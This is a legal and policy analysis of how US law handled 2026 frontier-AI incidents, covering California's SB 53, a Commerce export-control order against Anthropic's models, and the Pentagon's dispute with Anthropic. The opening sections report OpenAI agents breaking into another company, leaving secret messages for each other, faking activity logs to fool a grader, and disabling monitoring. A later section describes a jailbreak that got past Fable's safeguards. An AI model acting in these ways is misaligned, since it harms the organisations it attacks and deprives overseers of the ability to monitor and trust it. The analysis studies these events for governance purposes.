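A single injury can meet the statute's threshold if a developer loses control of a model, though news reports often describe the threshold as 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. Both happened in July, but under the definition they count only as ways of causing mass casualties or enormous damage. California's legislators foresaw this kind of event but wrote a duty that seems to exclude it.

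The dispute is therefore about deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Arnold and Llerena thought the test was arguably not "designed to elicit" deception, because OpenAI was measuring hacking ability on set tasks. The hardest condition to meet was increased catastrophic risk, since the harm was limited to one company's costs.

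On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Later that month METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups that OpenAI had let in to investigate, reported that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make deception easier to argue than it was when Snow testified, but they probably don't settle the matter. The statute requires deception aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring, and *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) describes the tampering as an attempt to fool an automated grader. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which seems closer to the statute's wording.

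The wording also gives companies a reason to describe incidents carefully. The incident looks more reportable if OpenAI says that its agents deceived it, whereas blaming a sandbox that staff misconfigured makes it look like ordinary carelessness, which helps anyone suing for negligence. Nguyen and colleagues want officials to ignore talk of "rogue" agents and start with what managers decided, such as resuming the tests on 7 July. This is sound advice for a lawsuit, but SB 53 requires officials to ask what the model did.

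Arnold and Llerena object to the structure of the reporting duty as well as its threshold. Reporting depends on whether a model was deceptive or the risk has increased, which a developer often cannot tell until someone has investigated. They would have developers report anything unexpected that reveals a dangerous capability or a security failure, even if nobody was hurt. They also want the state to have investigative powers, because current laws require reports to include little more than a date and a short summary.

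A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That limit is reasonable, since a state office would learn little from thousands of reports of trivial events. But 700 agents breaking into another company over several days is not trivial, and OpenAI's own leaders have since called for the law to be strengthened. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident.

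### Did existing law work?

Lopez, the founder of the AI Rights Institute, expresses confidence in general law, arguing that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Nguyen and colleagues share that confidence. They see the intrusion as a series of ordinary failures in safeguards and management, for which officials can hold a company responsible without first resolving questions about machine intentions. The investigations offer some support for this view. By mid-November, one state had sued over the intrusion and another had cited it in a request for an injunction. If California's complaint is accurate, its investigators also obtained the figure of more than 80 losses of control, which is probably the most important number to emerge from the affair.

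MIT Technology Review, as summarized by Newsroom America, said that state AI laws gave governments no authority to demand information about anything short of a catastrophe, so officials had to use powers from other laws or sue. Legislatures wrote those other laws to catch companies that scam their customers, which makes them a poor basis for thoroughly investigating a cybersecurity failure. Wilf-Townsend thinks it is sensible for states to start with flexible older laws, but that it would be a mistake to conclude that they need no new ones.

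The record on access to information supports the critics more than the defenders. Most of what outsiders know about July comes from reports by OpenAI, Hugging Face, and METR and Redwood, which no court had ordered. METR and Redwood could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning in May. They also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation had been, and OpenAI kept the final say over publication. Legal pressure may have encouraged OpenAI to publish as much as it did, but so may the public outcry, and nobody can separate their effects. Officials say they got very little when they relied on compulsion alone, as with California's subpoenas.

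The powers borrowed from computer crime and consumer protection law have done less for the other tasks of governance. OpenAI shut down the models itself before any official had sent a demand. No court has set a standard for testing, and Hugging Face has received no damages. However, courts can still review how officials use these powers, since OpenAI can contest a subpoena or an injunction before a judge. This is an advantage over the informal pressure the federal government put on the company in June over the release of GPT-5.6.

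A better consumer protection statute would not help officials learn of incidents sooner. A subpoena is useful only to officials who already suspect something, and in July the states learned of the intrusion because Hugging Face noticed and announced it. Officials had no reason to ask about the German wiki and RubyGems incidents, which took place in May, until outside researchers found them. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered learned what had happened only because Anthropic reviewed its own records.

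## The June 2026 export control order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours the company had switched off its two newest models for every user in the world. Commerce relied on export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. It had never before used them to take a commercial AI product off the market, and lawyers still disagree about whether it had the power to do so.

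### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives Commerce its main authority over exports that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover physical goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as the blueprints for an engine part. To determine whether it needs a licence, an exporter checks whether its product is on BIS's published list of sensitive items, where the product is going, who will use it and for what. If it needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments also review the application. Exporting without a required licence can lead to civil and criminal penalties.

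If a chip designer in California shows controlled blueprints to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, US regulations treat this as an export to China, known as a deemed export, even though the blueprints never cross a border. US citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals", such as refugees, are exempt, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*. Universities and technology companies often apply for deemed export licences so that foreign staff can work on controlled projects.

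BIS can also require a licence for a transaction its published list doesn't cover by sending one company a private "is-informed" letter, which takes effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. A broader public rule often follows. Secrecy and speed make sense for these sales because a public proposal would give the buyer months to stock up.

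### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable had strong protections against misuse for hacking and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
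|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | Commerce's letter arrives at 5:21 pm in Washington, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet Commerce officials |
| 18 June | Four members of the House, two from each party, send Commerce twelve questions |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
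| 26 June | Commerce lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable returns worldwide |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. In it, he required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened penalties for disobedience, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

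Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It had little reason to build such a check earlier, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) had said in an advisory opinion that cloud companies did not need to ask about customers' nationality.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that a control on the model's weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, as well as the listed institutions and their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption applied only to Mythos and did not mention Fable, the version ordinary customers used.

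When Lutnick lifted the controls four days later, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to a letter seen by Reuters and described by the broadcaster DW. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the company's commitments in more detail. Anthropic would give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, warn them quickly of serious flaws, and supply staff and computing power for joint research.

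### Two accounts of the flaw

Both sides agree that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, meaning a way of prompting Fable that got past some of its safeguards. The two sides disagree about how much the jailbreak allowed users to do and how Anthropic reacted.

The administration gave most of its account through unnamed officials. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cited a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness", and reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of Trump's June order on AI. According to this account, the company dismissed the government's concerns and said its chief executive, Dario Amodei,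 was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He described the result of the jailbreak as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic's account contradicts nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. It says the vulnerabilities Fable identified were few, minor and already known. A source close to the company told Fox Business that there had been no retreat or refusal, and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source said the government's first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable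 down within 90 minutes.

Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon for two weeks, then published test results in which three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce office that tests frontier models, agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong.

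No outsider has properly checked either account. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026), but it has not published that evaluation. Anthropic was testing its own product, and its statement of 12 June did not mention the exploit code. Anthropic's comparison with other models is the best public evidence because outsiders can repeat it, but it covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained from Fable, and a more determined attacker might have got further.

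The way the dispute ended doesn't settle it either. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. A patch for one technique is to be expected if the flaw was narrow, but it is also consistent with Sacks's claim that the government had asked only for a fix.

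### What section 4817 requires

The first of the two legal grounds cited in Lutnick's letter was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act. The U.S. Code's *§ 4817* requires the Commerce Secretary to control certain emerging technologies, if necessary through interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress had therefore approved is-informed letters as a way to control a new technology before a full rule is ready, which gives the government more support than the surprised reaction to the order might suggest.

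But the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets out how the government must identify it. Several departments must take part and consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect American research and whether controls would work. The process must also "include a notice and comment period", in which the public can respond to a proposal.

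Kessler testified that Lutnick's letter had no interagency review and did not need one. Is-informed letters in general may well not need it, since the other departments review licence applications and not the decision to require a licence. But this does not answer the objection about subsection (a), which concerns an earlier step. Commerce would have to show that the government had already identified models like Fable through the required process. The four House members asked about this in Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They also asked for the factual basis for the order and what Anthropic would have to do to get it lifted.

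When the Secretary decides how strict a control should be, the section also requires him to consider which countries are already under restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. Lutnick imposed the same requirement on Britain as on Russia. A court would probably not strike down the order for that alone, because an official can consider a factor and still give it little weight.

The other limit, which has had less attention, is that the Secretary cannot use section 4817 against anything described in section 1702(b) of the same title, which includes "informational materials" such as books and films. That exemption, known as the Berman Amendment, comes from the law on economic sanctions. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, describes the amendment as a limit on sanctions that export controls lack. That is true of export controls in general, but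 the limit does apply to controls based on section 4817. By citing that section, Commerce gave its opponents an argument they might not otherwise have had. They would still need to persuade a judge that a model that writes new text for each user is like a book. The judge in the Garcia case faced a similar question about chatbots and free speech and declined to decide it.

### A rule about military intelligence

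The letter's other ground was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence by notifying one company. The bureau's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* allows this for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user, or support a military-intelligence use, in certain countries. The rule covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, as well as countries under broader restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea.

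The government would argue that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, would want a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws. It would add that the GRU could open an account through a front company in any country, so a licence requirement limited to Russia would achieve nothing. The rule also covers listed agencies "wherever located". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, accepts that public reports about the models' abilities give the claim of risk some factual basis.

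Still, it is hard to call every use of a model by every foreigner a set of "specific exports". If the chance that a buyer is a front company were enough to trigger this rule, BIS could use it to restrict worldwide sales of almost anything a spy might buy, and naming countries in it would serve little purpose. The definition of military-intelligence use is also narrow. It covers work such as developing, operating or repairing listed military items in support of an intelligence unit, so ordinary hacking may not qualify. The government would do better to rely on the user's identity than on the use. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

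Semafor reported that US officials were concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern would have fit the rule better than the jailbreak did, and a letter restricting the company's access would have resembled BIS's earlier letters about chips. Because Lutnick gave no reasons, nobody outside the government can tell how much this concern mattered.

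Under section 744.22, officials must also review licence applications with a presumption of denial. Lutnick explained in his letter how Anthropic could apply, but the rule he cited made refusal likely. This may explain why the company negotiated to have the whole order removed.

### Whether a model is technology and access is an export

Both grounds assume that Anthropic was exporting something the regulations cover. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out that whether it was depends on what the government meant to control.

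| What the government controls | Who would be affected | Fit with the regulations |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic's foreign employees, and anyone abroad who received a copy | Good |
| Dangerous answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who obtain them | Arguable |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user, whatever they ask | Doubtful |

Model weights fit export controls best because a person with enough computing power can use them to run a copy of the model. The Biden administration put certain weights on the control list in January 2025, but Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A control on weights would not have affected Fable's customers, because they never receive the weights.

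Another possibility is that the models' answers are controlled exports. If Fable writes code that exploits a flaw in a bank's software, that text could be information someone needs to develop or use hacking tools that the regulations already cover. It would then be "technology", and sending it to a user in Paris would be an export in the ordinary sense. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Section 734.15* (2016) defines a release to include written exchanges of technology with a foreign person, which describes a conversation with a chatbot fairly well. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick's letter named two models but no particular answers. Mayer Brown adds that the letter did not identify any controlled item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use. Most of what Fable writes has nothing to do with hacking, and this theory would not restrict a foreigner who asks it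 for a recipe.

To cover everyone, Commerce had to treat access to the model as the export, which mostly contradicts its own past statements. In the 2009 opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that renting out computing power was a service outside the regulations, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. Those customers ran their own programs, so an AI company's position is somewhat different. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covers a closer case, in which people used a seller's software over the internet without downloading it. BIS said that no software had been exported, but added that "there may be export of technology in this context", and the government's lawyers would surely have quoted that clause. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions, and another from 2011, are still on the BIS website and that companies widely rely on them.

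Applying export controls to foreigners inside the United States raises a separate difficulty. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) treats releasing technology or source code to them as a deemed export but expressly excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Commerce might argue that access to a model amounts to a release because it allows distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers to huge numbers of questions. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that if the chance of reconstruction does not make object code a release, the chance of distillation should not make access one. This reply is strong on the text but weaker on policy, because distillation is a practical way to copy some of a model's abilities, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies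 of doing it.

The essay also suggests that an exemption for published software might have covered Anthropic. That argument seems less promising, since the company sold access to Fable and never published the model.

Rozenshtein made a modest claim when he called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. He thought it "far from clear" that remote use is an export, and he expected the government to need evidence that Fable's safeguards were too weak to block dangerous answers. His position is closer to the critics' than "facially plausible" suggests. Existing export law gives Commerce a reasonable claim to control weights and a respectable one to control some answers, but the shutdown depended on its claim to control access, which has the weakest legal support.

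### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had already considered the gap. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would extend export controls to a foreign person's access to a controlled item through a network connection, according to CongressDocket's *Remote Access Security Act*. It was mainly a response to Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres because they cannot buy them. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* listed the bill as still with the Senate Banking Committee in August.

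Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power. That is fair evidence of what the House believed, but courts are wary of interpreting an old law based on a bill that has not passed, since legislators sometimes vote to confirm a power that an agency already has. The bill would let BIS regulate access to items subject to export controls, but it would not settle whether a model is such an item. Nor would it by itself specify how dangerous a model must be before the government restricts it.

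### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic complied with the order and did not challenge it in court. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company had filed confidentially to go public earlier that month, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. A long fight over whether it could sell its best product would probably have hurt it more than a quick settlement. Anthropic was also already suing the Pentagon for labeling it a supply-chain risk.

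On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, built on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and that the models and their answers were protected informational materials.

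A lawsuit against the order would have been hard to win. People who challenge an agency's decision usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge ask whether the agency had good reasons and enough evidence. The U.S. Code's *§4821. Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts export controls from this review. Apart from constitutional claims, a plaintiff can argue only that officials acted entirely outside their authority. Such a claim requires a breach of "clear and mandatory" limits. In *Changji Esquel*, the federal appeals judge Katsas (2022) considered one from a Chinese textile company, which failed to win an injunction. FedEx lost a similar case that year, in which the same court deferred to the executive branch on national security, according to Justia's *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022).

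An export order can therefore rest on a doubtful reading of the law and still survive in court. Legion's best argument would have been that section 4817 plainly requires the government to identify a technology, after public comment, before controlling it. The exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act would not excuse Commerce from a step the export statute requires. But the government could have answered that section 744.22 was sufficient authority by itself, and Legion would then have had to show that "specific exports" clearly excludes a worldwide order. That is a good reading of the phrase, though perhaps not the only one.

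No judge considered these arguments. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* recounts that Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Commerce could send another such letter because the case left that question undecided.

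### How the order did as governance

Commerce acted only three days after the release, but it is unclear whether the order prevented any harm. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker could have got the same help from GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale, or from Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that American export controls could not withdraw. The shutdown also took Mythos away from the organisations that were using it to protect their systems, and the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them.

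Commerce could also plausibly restrict a model that a company has never released, because weights are the easiest part of a model to classify as technology and giving them to a foreign employee is a deemed export. This would seriously hinder frontier developers, which employ many foreign researchers. But it would be an odd safety rule, since American staff could continue the same dangerous experiment.

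The letter set no standard for other developers to follow. Anthropic complained that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything, because every known safeguard has flaws of that kind. The company is now drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first two measures by Anthropic's account and high by the administration's. With an agreed scale, the two sides would at least have known which fact they needed to check.

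Commerce could write a standard without a new act of Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that make a model worrying and publish a control in an existing category for newly identified items. That would be a new legal provision in the sense used here. It would also answer Frazier's call, in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (2026), for the government to treat like cases alike. Frazier, who opposes early state liability rules for AI, wants Congress to set the framework. Kessler told the House committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

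Officials did gain access to information, but the law did not compel Anthropic to provide it, because an is-informed letter requires a company to stop the restricted activity without requiring it to explain anything. Anthropic offered early testing and rapid warnings while it was trying to get its product restored. If it broke those promises, Commerce would have no agreement to enforce and could only threaten another letter. The controls gave Legion no compensation for the weeks its programmers could not work.

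The order did worst at keeping official power open to review. Anthropic disclosed it to the public, and its wording came out in a leak. *The Fable Fiasco*, by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the export control order with Trump's June order, which had disclaimed mandatory licensing, and concludes that Commerce imposed such licensing with even less process. In July, when Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

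## Other executive powers and voluntary agreements

Export controls are one of several powers a president can use on frontier developers without a new act of Congress. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey by the Institute for Law & AI, ranks these powers by their likely value for tracking and licensing models, with the Defense Production Act first and export controls second.

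| Power | What it allows | Main limit for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | The government can demand information from companies, move its own orders to the front of the queue and subsidize production | Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | In a declared emergency, the president can block or set conditions on dealings with foreigners | Both the threat and the transaction need a foreign element |
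| Procurement law | Agencies can attach safety conditions to their contracts | A company can turn down federal business |
| Section 6(b) of the FTC Act | The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to hand over confidential business information for an industry study, without alleging wrongdoing | It produces only information |
| Foreign investment review | The president can block a foreign purchase of an American company | Most decisions by developers involve no such purchase |
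| Section 606(c) of the Communications Act | In a war or national emergency, the president can close or seize certain electronic devices, perhaps including data centres | No president has used it, and courts might not apply it to AI |

By December 2026 the government had abandoned its main use of the first power on the list and was getting much of what it wanted from developers by asking.

### The Defense Production Act

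President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on section 705 of the Act, which lets the president collect information needed for national defence. By the end of January 2024 the Commerce Department was requiring developers to report on how they trained their most powerful models and who held the weights. Developers also had to hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

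Republican politicians and some industry lobbyists objected that Congress had written the Act to increase production, not to supervise it. According to the institute's survey, that argument is legally dubious, though the requirement was unusual. Commerce had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of defence industries, the last of them on AI in 1994, whereas the reports Biden required had no end date. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but had not finished it when Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

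Federal officials have had no better way to obtain information since. The reports were due while a model was still in training, and officials did not have to suspect anyone of wrongdoing first, as they usually do before issuing a subpoena. The requirement was weak because it depended on an executive order. Section 705 remained in force after that order ended, so a later president could revive the requirement if Congress keeps the Act in force. When the institute wrote its survey, most of the Act was due to expire in September 2025.

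In February 2026, Pete Hegseth, Trump's secretary of defense (now also called secretary of war), still thought he could use this power, but for nearly the opposite purpose. He threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply its Claude models without restrictions on their use. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the threat.

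Hegseth would presumably have relied on the Act's first title, which lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. Officials used this power during the Covid pandemic to get masks and ventilators sooner. It is more doubtful that the government could use it to change a product's terms. Commerce's regulations allow a company to reject a priority order if the buyer will not accept the company's regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its restrictions were such terms. No court considered the argument because Hegseth never carried out the threat.

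The same title lets the president allocate scarce materials. The survey suggests that officials could, in theory, reserve advanced chips for developers that met licensing conditions. It describes this as unlikely because no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War.

Section 708, a gentler provision, might do more for safety. It gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved for national defence. Rival developers could use it to share warnings about dangerous capabilities, or even to agree to slow the training of larger models.

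### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the usual legal basis for American sanctions. Once the president declares an emergency that comes largely from abroad, the government can "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions involving a foreign country or national. By the institute's count, presidents had relied mainly on this Act in 65 of the 71 emergencies declared since 1976.

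Biden's order applied this power to cloud computing. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips can rent time on them, so the order required the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who might be training a powerful model for cyberattacks. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

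The Act could support something closer to licensing. The survey suggests that a president could make American developers pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. This requirement might also affect the domestic market, even though it would formally apply only to foreign sales. Anthropic's experience in June showed that a developer may be unable to separate its foreign users from its American ones, and few developers would give up foreign markets.

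Such a rule would face legal obstacles. The Berman Amendment, which exempts informational materials from the Act, might cover model weights or a chatbot's answers. Judges may also be less willing than they once were to read the Act broadly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act did not authorize Trump's tariffs, even though tariffs are a way of regulating foreign trade. A president would also have to argue that an American company's model is a foreign threat, which is easier if the danger is hacking by a hostile state than if it is an accident in a California laboratory.

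### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government can also put pressure on AI companies as a customer. The military began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The company allowed the military some uses it denies to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those terms, because it could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

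In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not anticipated how much surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened to either invoke the Defense Production Act or label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military technology.

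Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced on X that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designations came days later under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that a company excluded under the newer statute has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

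| | 2010 provision (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Next step | Permanent injunction against the government | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

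Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's entire reasoning was in a four-page memorandum, which an official wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the result. In it, the official warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not do this, because a deployed model does not change and the company has no access to it. The government then argued that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update, but the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, the official who had called the company an unacceptable threat emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal.

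Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. She also held that the 2010 provision gave Hegseth no power to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He also found that Hegseth had acted within the Constitution because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The wording of the two statutes explains some of the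 difference between the rulings. One refers to an "adversary", a term that is hard to apply to a company that openly negotiates over its contract, while the statute before the D.C. Circuit refers to a "person", which includes a company.

Anthropic says in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court used a dictionary to define key terms even though Congress had described the threats it meant. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies, though CCIA had joined a brief supporting Anthropic. Morse (2026), in *The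 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

The Pentagon had a reasonable worry. One official testified that Anthropic had wanted the military to call it in real time for permission to depart from either restriction, which no commander would want to do during an operation. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but not to call Anthropic a saboteur. The label mattered far more than the lost contract. Anthropic told Lin that the government's actions, if reinstated, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of its Pentagon agreement.

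The institute's survey described the opposite use of procurement, in which the government would buy only from developers that followed safety rules and might also forbid its contractors from dealing with developers that did not. The survey described this ban as "novel and aggressive" but likely to survive in court. Lin's ruling does not settle whether it would, because Hegseth used a statute about sabotage, while the ban in the survey would be a published contract clause under general procurement law. So far, though, the clearest use of federal buying power on a frontier developer has been an attempt to remove safety restrictions.

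### Testing before release

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is the administration's main policy on frontier models. It gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary framework and a classified test of models' hacking ability, with a threshold that determines which models the framework covers. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government up to 30 days' early access, and help choose the trusted partners that get access next. The order cites no particular statute and needs none, because no developer has to take part.

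*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials met the 1 August deadline but would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. The fullest account of the framework's contents, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), comes from a Chinese business outlet. It describes a closed meeting on 4 August at which White House officials told more than ten companies that the tests would not, for now, cover models whose weights anyone can download.

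That exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. A test before release matters most for the models the framework exempts, because nobody can recall weights once they have been downloaded. The test also measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at finding software flaws would fall below the threshold.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further gaps. A major developer could decline to take part, and 30 days may be too short to find a serious problem. The government would also collect sensitive details about every leading model, making its own systems an attractive target.

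OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows how voluntary testing can work in practice. In June, the government asked OpenAI to limit the model's release to a small group. The framework did not yet exist, so there was no published standard for the model to meet. Officials approved access customer by customer, according to Gao. OpenAI could legally have refused, but Commerce had forced Anthropic's newest models off the market two weeks earlier. The law firm HSF Kramer wrote that the threat of sudden export controls made it risky for a company to stay out of a nominally voluntary review. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

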